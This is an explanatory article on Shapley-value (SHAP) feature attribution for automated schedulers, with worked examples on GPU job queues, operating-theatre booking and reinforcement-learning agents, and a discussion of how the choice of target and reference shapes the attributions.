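# Shapley-value feature attribution for explaining automated scheduling and resource-allocation decisions

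## Shapley attribution and the schedulers it is used on

Shapley-value attribution explains a predictive model's output by dividing the difference between that output and a comparison output among the model's inputs. Each input receives a signed number, which is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members achieve together. The best-known form of Shapley attribution is SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for applying it to machine-learning models.

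One use of Shapley attribution is to explain schedulers, which are automated systems that decide who or what gets a limited resource, and when. They start jobs on shared computing clusters, book operating theatres, sequence work on factory machines and assign shifts. People whose jobs are still queuing, or whose preferred shifts went to colleagues, will want to know why. They usually ask about their case in comparison with another, such as why someone else's job ran before theirs.

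A model's features are its inputs, such as hours waited or free processor capacity. An attribution is the signed number assigned to a feature. The target is the model output being explained. The reference is the case, or set of cases, used for comparison (software manuals call it the "background" or "baseline"). Changing the reference changes the attributions.

Attribution is narrower than explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as decomposing a single prediction into a contribution from each feature. They distinguish it from causal analysis, which concerns how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

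### Three kinds of scheduler

Many textbook scheduling problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance quickly. Real operations add changing information and short deadlines. Machine learning can take over part of the work, and *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 101 studies by what the learned part does. This section uses a coarser division into three arrangements, based on which number the model produces and what happens to that number afterwards, because these matter most for attribution.

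In the simplest schedulers, a model scores every waiting candidate and a fixed rule serves the highest score first. Liu and colleagues' Neural DAG Scheduling handles sets of tasks where some must finish before others can begin. Its model sets the priorities of all the tasks in one pass, and a conventional procedure called list scheduling then builds the schedule from them. The score is the obvious target for Shapley attribution, but the fixed procedure also enforces constraints, so a candidate with a high score can wait because it does not fit.

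Other schedulers feed a forecast to an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule that best meets a stated objective within stated constraints. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the records of 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 features, to predict how long an upcoming procedure would last. A hospital could pass such predictions to an optimiser that assigns theatres and start times. Shapley attribution would then explain why the model predicted a long operation, but not why the patient was given a particular slot, which also depends on the objective, the constraints and the forecasts for other patients. Liu and colleagues call an arrangement "solver-led" when the conventional optimiser can change anything the learned output sets.

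The remaining kind learns to make the scheduling decisions themselves, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by acting and receiving feedback. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the standard terms:

- The state is what the agent observes at the moment of decision. On a computing cluster it might include the queue, the waiting times and the number of free processors.
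- An action is one of the choices open to the agent in that state, such as starting a particular job or holding the processors back.
- The reward is the number that comes back after each action. A designer might set it at −1 for every job still waiting.
- The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities of actions.
- The expected return is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a given action in that state, if it then follows its policy.

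The return from step $t$ is $R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose three jobs are waiting after the next action, then two, then one, then none. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is −3 − 1.8 − 0.81, or −5.61. An agent that clears the queue sooner has a return closer to zero.

According to Liu and colleagues, standard examples include learned dispatching policies for the job shop, a factory problem in which each job must visit several machines in a set order. Such a policy builds the schedule one decision at a time, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. Attributing one action therefore means taking the current queue as given, even where the policy's earlier choices produced it. Attribution can also target different outputs, such as the probability of an action or the expected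 return, and the results can differ.

### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

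A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N$ and a rule $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. Passing a vote takes a majority, which any two parties have together but none has alone, so $v$ is 1 for every coalition of two or three parties and 0 otherwise. If the parties join one at a time, the second to join always raises $v$ from 0 to 1, and each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. Averaged over the six orders, each party's contribution is one third. This is its Shapley value, and it means that the party with two seats has as much voting power as each party with 49.

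In general, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the outcome changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one member, and 1/3 when $S$ has two. So the formula averages the marginal contributions of $i$ over all joining orders, with identical terms grouped together.

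The formula follows from four conditions, or axioms, for a fair division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount to be divided, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally receive equal shares. If $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the shares in each, $\phi_i(\alpha u+\beta v)=\alpha\phi_i(u)+\beta\phi_i(v)$.
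- Nullity: a player who never changes the outcome receives nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.

Shapley proved that only one division of the total satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, which gives nothing to players who contribute nothing. Uniqueness requires all four. For example, splitting the total equally among all players satisfies the first three but gives a share to players who contributed nothing.

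To apply the Shapley value to a model, we treat the features of one case as the players and the model's output as the outcome. The coalition value $v(S)$ is then the output assigned to the case when only the features in $S$ count as known. A model normally needs all its inputs to produce an output, so someone has to decide what to substitute for the unknown ones.

### From game theory to SHAP

Lipovetsky and Conklin used Shapley values in 2001 to measure the importance of overlapping predictors in regression models, before anyone had used them on single predictions. Their approach requires a new model for every subset of the features. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) with applying Shapley values to individual predictions.

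Štrumbelj and Kononenko were dissatisfied with methods that hide one feature at a time and record how much the prediction changes. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", for example, hiding either input leaves the result at 1 because the other input is enough to determine it. Such methods therefore wrongly treat both inputs as irrelevant.

They addressed this by considering every subset of the inputs. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected result is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1. The Shapley value splits this increase of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each input. To handle hidden inputs, the 2009 version of the method retrained the classifier on each subset, whereas the 2010 version kept one classifier and averaged its output over the possible values of the hidden inputs.

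Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, wrote of "expectation Shapley values", or ES values. A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, they renamed them SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). They noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.

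Lundberg and Lee then showed that only the Shapley values give an explanation of this additive form with three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. LIME with its usual settings does not have all three properties.

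The result holds only for a fixed treatment of unknown features. Lundberg and Lee defined a coalition value as the model's expected output given the known features, and they often assumed that features were independent to make the computation practical. The axioms do not specify how to define coalition values, so analysts who fill in unknown features differently can obtain different attributions for the same prediction, each satisfying the axioms for its own coalition values. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

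Exact computation is also generally slow, since each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles (2018)* presented a much faster exact algorithm for models made of many decision trees.

### A worked example with two jobs

A small scheduler shows the whole calculation. Two jobs wait on a cluster of GPUs, the processors that do most machine-learning work, and only one can start now. The scheduler scores each job and starts the one with the higher score:

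score = W + 10P + 2PW − G

W is the number of hours waited, P is the priority (0 for ordinary, 1 for high) and G is the number of GPUs requested. The term 2PW makes each hour of waiting count more for high-priority jobs. A learned model would rarely have such a short formula, but the calculation would work the same way because it needs only the model's outputs.

Job A has waited 5 hours, has ordinary priority and requests 8 GPUs, so its score is 5 + 0 + 0 − 8 = −3. Job B has waited 2 hours, has high priority and requests 4 GPUs, so its score is 2 + 10 + 4 − 4 = 12. B therefore starts first, although A has queued longer.

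The owner of job A asks why job B went first. The target is A's score and the reference is job B, so the difference to explain is −15 points. For each subset of features, the method computes the score using A's values for those features and B's values for the rest. Sarpong and Commey call this the single-reference form.

| Features taken from A | W | P | G | Coalition value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
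| none | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| W | 5 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| P | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| W and P | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| W and G | 5 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| P and G | 2 | 0 | 8 | −6 |
| all | 5 | 0 | 8 | −3 |

The top and bottom rows are real jobs, and the other six are mixtures of them that nobody submitted. We then change B into A one feature at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and record how much each step changes the score.

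| Order of replacement | Step for W | Step for P | Step for G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W, P, G | +9 | −20 | −4 |
| W, G, P | +9 | −20 | −4 |
| P, W, G | +3 | −14 | −4 |
| P, G, W | +3 | −14 | −4 |
| G, W, P | +9 | −20 | −4 |
| G, P, W | +3 | −14 | −4 |
| Average | +6 | −17 | −4 |

The averages are the attributions, and they add up to −15, as the efficiency property requires. Compared with B, job A lost 17 points on priority and 4 on its larger request, and it gained 6 on its longer wait.

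The method averages over orders because, as the rows also show, a single order would credit the wait with either 9 points or 3, depending on whether the priority had already changed. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found the same dependence on order in an older shortcut for decision trees, which follows only the order in which the tree tests the features. In a tree that represents a logical AND, where all the features matter equally, the shortcut gave too little credit to features tested near the top.

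The results differ between orders only because of the term 2PW. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method isolates it by separating each feature's effect alone from the effect a group of features has only in combination. Starting from B, replacing W alone adds 9 points and replacing P alone subtracts 14. If these effects added, replacing both would subtract 5, but the score falls by 11, from 12 to 1. The remaining −6 is the interaction between P and W, the only interaction in this score.

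Neither feature could have produced those 6 points alone, so the Shapley value charges half to each:

- W: 9 − 3 = +6
- P: −14 − 3 = −17
- G: −4, with no interaction to share

The equal split is a convention that follows from the axioms, not a finding about the scheduler. Someone who saw only the three attributions could not tell that an interaction existed. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to show interactions separately. These values form a table with separate entries for main effects and pairwise interactions. Job A's table would have main effects of +9, −14 and −4, and the −6 interaction between W and P would appear as −3 in each of their two shared cells.

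Readers can also easily mistake an attribution for a forecast of what a change would do. If job A had waited 2 hours, like B, with everything else about it the same, its score would have been −6. Its three extra hours therefore added 3 points to its score, whereas the attribution for waiting time is 6. If A had instead had high priority, its score would have risen by 20 points to 17 and it would have started ahead of B, but the attribution for priority is 17 points.

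### Reading the plot of a single decision

SHAP software usually presents one decision as a waterfall plot. According to *SHAP's waterfall plot*, a page of the software's documentation, the plot starts at the bottom with the expected output over the reference cases. Each row adds one feature's attribution to the running total, which ends at the model's output for the case. Red bars show positive attributions and blue bars show negative ones. Grey text beside each feature name gives the feature's value.

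The rows run from the largest attribution at the top to the smallest at the bottom. The software shows ten rows by default, and if the model has too many features to fit, it merges those with the smallest attributions into one row. A merged row can hide features whose attributions have opposite signs.

For job A, with B as the only reference case, the plot starts at 12. The lowest row is a blue bar for G that lowers the total to 8. Above it, a red bar for W raises the total to 14, and a long blue bar for P lowers it to −3. Each bar is an average over all orders, and the bars are laid end to end by size, so the intermediate totals need not match any output of the model. The total of 14 is not the score of any job, and combining A's wait and GPU request with B's priority actually gives 17, as the first table shows. The total of 8 does match the score of B with A's GPU request, because G is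 not part of the interaction.

The units on the axis also need checking. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree-based package, SHAP values are in log-odds by default, where zero means a probability of 50 per cent. If such a model estimated whether a request should go ahead, an attribution of +1 would multiply the odds by about 2.7. The change in percentage points would depend on the starting probability.

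The force plot, an older design that Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2016 paper, presents the same numbers in a single horizontal bar. Red segments push the output to the right of the base value, blue segments push it to the left, and each segment's length is the size of the attribution.

Neither plot shows how the output would change if a feature took another value. In an example from the documentation, a model predicts whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowered the predicted probability of a high income. A second plot, covering many people, shows that this surprising result fits a pattern in the model, in which small capital gains lower the prediction more than no gains do. The plot for one person could not show this pattern, and the documentation does not establish the reason for it.

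### Local and global explanations

A waterfall plot is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision. A global explanation summarises many decisions to describe the model's general behaviour. A simple way to build one is to compute the attributions for many cases and average their absolute values for each feature.

Suppose a third job, C, has waited 2 hours and has high priority, like B, but requests 12 GPUs. It scores 4 and also waits behind B. With B as reference, its attributions are 0 for W, 0 for P and −8 for G. The mean absolute attributions over jobs A and C are 3 for waiting time, 8.5 for priority and 6 for GPUs. Priority is therefore the most important feature globally, even though it did not contribute to job C's placement behind B.

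Averages also hide rare effects. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people and examined the individual attributions instead of reducing them to one figure per feature. This let them identify risk factors that matter a great deal for a small number of people but look minor in a population average. An operator who wants to know what drives a scheduler from week to week needs this kind of overview, while the owner of job C needs the local explanation, which attributes the whole 8-point gap to the GPU request.

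## Choosing which output to explain and what to compare it with

An analyst asking why a job was delayed could explain any of several scheduler outputs, including the job's own score, its margin behind the winning job, and the yes-or-no decision to start it. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning also has action probabilities and an expected return. The analyst has to pick one of these outputs as the target, and a feature can matter a great deal for one target and not at all for another.

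The analyst must also pick the reference, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the answer to "Compared to what?"

### Scores, margins and yes-or-no decisions

Job A (5 hours waited, ordinary priority, 8 GPUs) scored −3, and job B scored 12. The attributions for the difference were +6 for waiting time, −17 for priority and −4 for GPUs.

Suppose the analyst instead compares A with a typical job on the cluster, which has waited 3 hours, has ordinary priority and requests 2 GPUs. The typical job scores 1, which leaves only 4 points to explain. The attributions are now +2 for waiting time, 0 for priority and −6 for GPUs. Priority no longer contributes because A and the typical job have the same priority.

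Both sets of numbers are correct, but comparing A with the typical job could mislead A's owner into thinking a smaller request would have got the job started. With 2 GPUs, A would have scored 3, still far behind B.

A job's own score also doesn't depend on the other jobs in the queue. If A were alone in the queue, it would start at once with the same score and the same attributions. To account for B, the analyst can explain the margin, A's score minus B's. The players are then six features, three from each job. Both jobs are typical in the reference, so the margin is 0 there, and it is −15 for the actual jobs.

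By the linearity axiom, the margin's attributions are A's minus B's. B scored 11 points more than the typical job, with attributions of −2 for waiting time, +15 for priority and −2 for GPUs. These change sign in A's margin, so B's features account for 11 of the 15 points by which A lost, and A's own features account for the other 4. A waited mainly because the queue contained a job that scored well above the typical one, which could not be seen from A's score alone.

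Some models score the whole queue in one pass, and an analyst might want a single attribution for the entire ranking. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extends the Shapley axioms to models with several outputs and proves that this is not possible, because the only rule that satisfies all the axioms gives each output its own attributions. The analyst can still explain a margin, since it is a single number computed from two scores.

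Scores and margins both leave out the capacity limit. Suppose job D has waited 10 hours, has high priority and requests 12 GPUs. It scores 28, but only 8 GPUs are free, so the scheduler skips it and starts B. Relative to B, D's attributions are +24 for waiting time, 0 for priority and −8 for GPUs. These explain why D outscored B by 16 points, but D's owner wants to know why it is still waiting. Even the −8 doesn't reflect the shortage of GPUs, because the formula subtracts one point per requested GPU however many are free.

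To explain why D has to wait, the analyst must choose as the target the output of the whole procedure, including the check that the job fits, and include the number of free GPUs as a feature. If the reference is D itself at a moment when 16 GPUs were free, the decision changes from start to wait, and the whole change is attributed to the number of free GPUs.

A yes-or-no target comes closer to what most owners ask. Let it be 1 if a job scores at least 12, the score that won, and 0 otherwise. With B as the reference, the target falls from 1 to 0, and the attributions are +1/6 for waiting time, −5/6 for priority and −1/3 for GPUs. They come from the same six orders of replacement as before:

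- In five of the orders, switching to A's priority takes the score from 12 or more to below 12.
- In two of the orders, A's larger GPU request comes first and takes the score down to 8.
- In one of those two, A's longer wait comes next and lifts the score back to 17, before the change of priority lowers it again.

With the typical job as the reference, all three attributions are zero. Neither job reaches 12, and neither does any combination of their feature values, so there is no difference to divide among the features. A reader could easily take the zeros to mean that no feature matters, when they result from comparing one waiting job with another.

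| Target | Reference | Waiting time | Priority | GPUs | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A's score | Job B | +6 | −17 | −4 | −15 |
| A's score | Typical job | +2 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| A's margin over B | Typical job for both | +4 | −15 | −4 | −15 |
| Start or wait | Job B | +1/6 | −5/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Start or wait | Typical job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin row adds each feature's contributions in A and B. It differs slightly from the top row because the interaction between priority and waiting time divides differently when A and B are each compared with the typical job.

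The yes-or-no target hides near misses, because a job that scores 11.9 and a job that scores −3 both get 0. The threshold also depends on the queue, and is 12 here only because B happened to be in it. An owner deciding whether to resubmit the job with a smaller request needs the score or the margin as well.

### When an optimiser turns a forecast into a schedule

A model's output differs most from the final decision when a forecast feeds an optimiser. Suppose an operating theatre has 120 minutes left in the day, and the optimiser books an operation only if its forecast duration fits. The average forecast is 90 minutes. For one patient, the surgeon's past times add 25 minutes and the type of anaesthetic adds 10, so the forecast is 125 minutes and the patient does not get the slot.

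An attribution of the forecast gives +25 to the surgeon and +10 to the anaesthetic. But the two matter equally for the booking decision. Either addition alone would leave the forecast within 120 minutes, but together they push it over, so each receives −1/2.

The result also depends on the time available, which does not affect the forecast or its attributions. With 110 minutes left, the surgeon's 25 minutes alone would be enough to lose the patient the slot, but the anaesthetic's 10 would not, so the attributions would be −1 for the surgeon and 0 for the anaesthetic. With 130 minutes left, the patient would get the slot and both attributions would be 0.

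*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) describes how an optimiser divides the possible forecasts into regions, with every forecast in a region leading to the same decision. A change in the forecast, whatever its size, can alter the decision only if it crosses into another region.

Their remedy is to include the optimiser in the calculation. In decision-value attribution, the coalition value is the worth of the decision that the optimiser would make if it knew only some of the features, minus the worth of the decision it would make if it knew none:

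$$v(S)=U\bigl(g(\hat y_S)\bigr)-U\bigl(g(\hat y_\emptyset)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when only the features in $S$ are known, $g$ is the decision the optimiser makes from it, and $U$ is the worth of that decision in the units of the operator's objective. The analyst can measure worth either by assuming the full forecast is right ("pre-DVA") or by using what actually happened ("post-DVA").

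Attributions calculated before and after the event can have opposite signs. Suppose the hospital scores an operation that fits its slot at 100 points, one that overruns at −50 and an empty slot at 0. If the forecast of 125 minutes is right, refusing the slot avoids a loss of 50 points, and the surgeon and the anaesthetic are each attributed +25. If the operation actually takes 110 minutes, refusing the slot gives up 100 points, and each is attributed −50. A feature with a positive attribution before the event and a negative one after it made the optimiser's decisions worse than they would have been with the average forecast.

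Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also treat the optimiser's settings as players. An analyst could compare current theatre hours with longer ones and work out how much of the gain comes from the extra time, how much from better forecasts, and how much from having both. They tested the method on the timing of electricity storage and on ambulance coverage, and concluded that explanations of a forecast can be poor guides to the forecast's operational value.

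However, the method divides the value of a decision among the features, so it cannot distinguish between two equally good schedules. If a feature moves one patient from the morning to the afternoon and another from the afternoon to the morning, with no change in the objective, its attribution is zero. The method is therefore useful to an operator deciding which data to pay for, but much less useful to a patient who was moved. For the patient, the output to explain would have to be the slot itself, such as 1 for a morning place and 0 for any other, computed by running the optimiser on each combination of features.

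Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, explain a decision with a counterfactual, a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, rather than by dividing credit among the inputs. Someone names an alternative decision, and the method searches for the nearest circumstances in which that alternative would have been better. In one example, a delivery company's usual route across central Los Angeles differs from the recommended one. Changing only the time of day, from midday to morning, makes the usual route the best available.

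A "relative" explanation describes circumstances in which the alternative would do at least as well as the chosen decision, while an "absolute" one describes circumstances in which the alternative would be the best of all possible decisions. For a patient who wanted a nine o'clock operation, a relative explanation might describe circumstances in which the nine o'clock schedule beats the actual one but the optimiser would still have picked a third schedule. Some alternatives have neither kind of explanation because they are worse than the chosen decision in all circumstances.

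### Comparing with a rival or with the average

SHAP software usually uses a sample of past cases as the reference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the resulting attributions as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. The paper adds that there may be no case with the average output.

The two reference jobs used so far show the difficulty. Job B scores 12 and the typical job scores 1, so their average is 6.5, which is neither job's score. Compared with this pair, A's attributions are +4 for waiting time, −8.5 for priority and −5 for GPUs. Each is halfway between A's attribution compared with B and its attribution compared with the typical job.

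Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that this always happens in interventional attribution, which fills in unknown features from the reference without regard to the known ones. For $n$ reference cases $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i(r_k)$$

where $\phi_i(r_k)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when $r_k$ is the only reference. An explanation against a population is therefore an average of many explanations against single cases.

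Comparing with every job in a set differs from comparing with the average job. The average of B and the typical job has waited 2.5 hours, has a priority of 0.5 and requests 3 GPUs. No job can have half a priority level, and the formula gives this one a score of 7 instead of 6.5 because priority and waiting time interact. Another common reference that Sarpong and Commey list is a case with zero for every feature, which on this cluster would be a job that requests no GPUs.

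#### The case for contrastive references

Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. They draw on cognitive psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

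They tested this on a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, too high for a loan. The table shows the attributions for four of the model's five features, first when the applicant is compared with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
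| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that someone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would wrongly dismiss credit score, income and debt. The effect is modest, since recently opened accounts dominate both columns. A rejected applicant who wants to know what separates them from successful applicants would still learn more from the right-hand column.

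A stronger reason to distrust averages is that positive and negative attributions can cancel out. Suppose the reference consists of two ordinary-priority jobs that each request 8 GPUs, one of which has waited 1 hour and the other 9 hours. Job A's waiting time receives +4 against the first and −4 against the second, so its average attribution is zero, even though waiting time is the only difference between A and either job.

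Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of bicycle rentals. For a forecast of 210 rentals in one hour, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest absolute attribution in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with single reference cases. They recommend looking at the spread of the individual attributions before relying on their average.

Irrelevant references cause a different problem. A third model predicted whether an adult earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and Merrick and Taly asked why it gave a low probability to a well-educated person. When they drew reference values uniformly from the whole possible range, almost the entire attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. The person had no capital gains, like over 90 per cent of the people in the data. Uniform sampling almost never produces a gain of exactly zero, so the method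 compared the person with hypothetical people who almost all had capital gains. When the references were real people, the attribution for capital gains was −0.03.

They then sorted the real reference people into five groups with similar attributions. One group, 55 per cent of them, resembled the person and gave attributions close to zero. Another group, about 4 per cent, had very high predictions, and comparing the person with this group gave capital gains an attribution of −0.70. In two further groups with fairly high predictions, marital status and education accounted for most of the difference in prediction. Averaging over everyone had hidden these patterns. For a scheduler, the same sorting could separate the jobs that beat A on priority from those that beat it on size.

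#### The case for population averages

Whoever chooses a contrastive reference can influence which features appear to matter. An operator who wants to avoid discussing priority classes could compare job A only with other ordinary-priority jobs, and priority would then receive an attribution of exactly zero. In interventional attribution, any feature that has the same value in the explained case and in every reference case receives zero.

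There can be good reasons for such a restriction. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes, like Merrick and Taly, that people who ask for explanations have a contrasting outcome in mind. It adds that they may want to exclude some features, such as those nobody can change. A student who can never obtain high priority may reasonably want a comparison with ordinary jobs that started sooner. But the explanation should state the restriction, because otherwise the zero will look like a finding about the scheduler.

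Using a population average as the reference makes this kind of selection harder, provided the population is fixed in advance. It also gives every case the same reference, so subtracting job B's attributions from job A's explains the gap between their scores, as in the margin calculation. The subtraction doesn't explain that gap if each job has its own reference.

An operator who wants to see what is unusual about today's queue can use the average over last month's jobs as the reference. Averaging the signed attributions over those same jobs is not useful, because positive and negative departures from an average cancel out. Beechey and colleagues prove, for action probabilities and predicted returns in reinforcement learning, that if the reference is the agent's own distribution of visited states, each feature's attributions average to exactly zero over those states. Global summaries therefore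 use absolute values.

A person affected by a decision usually needs a comparison with other jobs. A sensible reference set is all the jobs that started while theirs was waiting, since a single competing job may be unusual, and someone would have to choose it. An auditor has reason to use both kinds of reference and to choose them before seeing any attributions. The reference jobs must also vary in whatever the auditor is investigating. If they all had the same priority as the job under review, for example, the attributions would show no effect of priority.

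### Behaviour, outcome and prediction in reinforcement learning

A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning has more quantities that could be explained, and they are easier to confuse. Beechey and colleagues separate three of them in a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Behaviour is the probability of taking an action, outcome is the agent's actual expected return, and prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

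Each target has its own coalition value. In the formulas below, $s$ is the state being explained, $S$ is the set of known features and $s_S$ is their values in that state. $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_S)$ is the share of time an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s'$, counting only time spent in states that match the known values. Weighting states this way is a form of conditional attribution, which fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones.

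For behaviour, the coalition value is the average probability of action $a$ over the matching states:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_S)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

For outcome, it is the expected return when the agent acts on partial information in state $s$ and normally everywhere else:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\bigl[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots \mid s_t=s\bigr]$$

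The policy $\mu_S$ uses the averaged action probabilities from the behaviour formula whenever the agent is in state $s$, and follows $\pi$ in all other states. For prediction, the coalition value is the average of the estimated return $\hat V$ over the matching states:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_S)\,\hat V(s')$$

In the outcome formula, missing information can change what the agent does and therefore the return it earns. The prediction formula measures only how much a feature helps predict the return of an agent that still sees everything, so the agent's actions stay the same.

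Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a road sign showing the direction and distance to the destination. The car turns right at the first junction, where turning left would give an equally short route. At the second it must turn left, because a right turn takes it off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. At both junctions, direction and distance receive equal attributions, because either one is enough to identify the junction.

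| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (expected return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each feature at the first junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Each feature at the second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but does not affect the return because both routes are equally good. The sign's prediction attribution is negative because it shows that the car is still far from its destination. At the second junction, a car that could not read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would drop from 9 to 4. The Shapley values divide those 5 points between the two features.

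To explain an agent's actions, analysts have often applied SHAP to its predicted return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a small grid to show why this fails. The features are the agent's x and y coordinates, and moving north is always the best action. The predicted return for moving north is 8 in the two squares further from the goal and 9 in the two nearer squares.

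For an agent in one of the further squares, the average prediction is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Learning y shows that the agent is in the further row, which lowers the prediction to 8, while learning x changes nothing. The attributions are therefore −0.5 for y and 0 for x. But the agent would move north whatever its y coordinate, and it would earn 8 points whether or not it knew y. The −0.5 therefore explains the prediction but not the choice of action.

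A scheduler that always starts the longest-waiting job would start the same job at any queue length. Long queues would still lower its predicted return, so queue length would receive a negative attribution, and a reader might wrongly think that the long queue made the scheduler pass over job A.

The reverse error is also possible. In another of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent playing noughts and crosses against an opponent that never makes a mistake must block a winning line. Every game between them ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square has a prediction attribution of zero. The outcome attributions are highest for the opponent's two marks, which determine where the agent must block.

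Applying SHAP to the chosen action is a problem when the scheduler outputs the number of the job it will start, because SHAP averages outputs whenever some features are unknown. The average of "start job 1" and "start job 3" is 2, which is a different job. For discrete actions, Beechey and colleagues therefore explain the probability of each action instead of the chosen action.

Even attributions for an action's probability can mislead when the question is about performance. In a third grid, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the x coordinate contributed more than the y coordinate to the probability of the best action, but both contributed equally to the expected return. Knowing x also made the worst action more likely, which the attribution for the best action alone did not show. An analyst explaining why a scheduler started B can guard against this by also computing attributions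 for the other available actions.

The owner of job A would normally want the behaviour target, such as the probability of starting A compared with the probability of starting B. An operator deciding whether to keep a sensor or data feed would want the outcome target. The outcome target takes the most work of the three because it requires estimating, usually by simulation, the returns of a scheduler acting on partial information. Exact SVERL calculations also cover every subset of features and average over all states, so large schedulers need approximations.

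## Handling features that move together

Many of a scheduler's inputs are related. The numbers of used and free processors on a cluster always add up to the same total. High demand for a part runs down its stock, and a long queue usually means long waits. Columns are also related when a model stores categories as one-hot codes, with a separate 0-or-1 column for each category. If a job in the "batch" class has a 1 in the batch column, it must have a 0 in the "interactive" and "maintenance" columns.

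Features that move together complicate Shapley attribution because it evaluates the model with some features known and the others filled in. If the known values come from a busy moment and the rest from a quiet one, the combination can describe a cluster state that could not occur. An analyst can avoid this by filling in values that fit the known ones, but then a feature may receive credit only because it moves with another. Researchers still disagree about which problem is worse.

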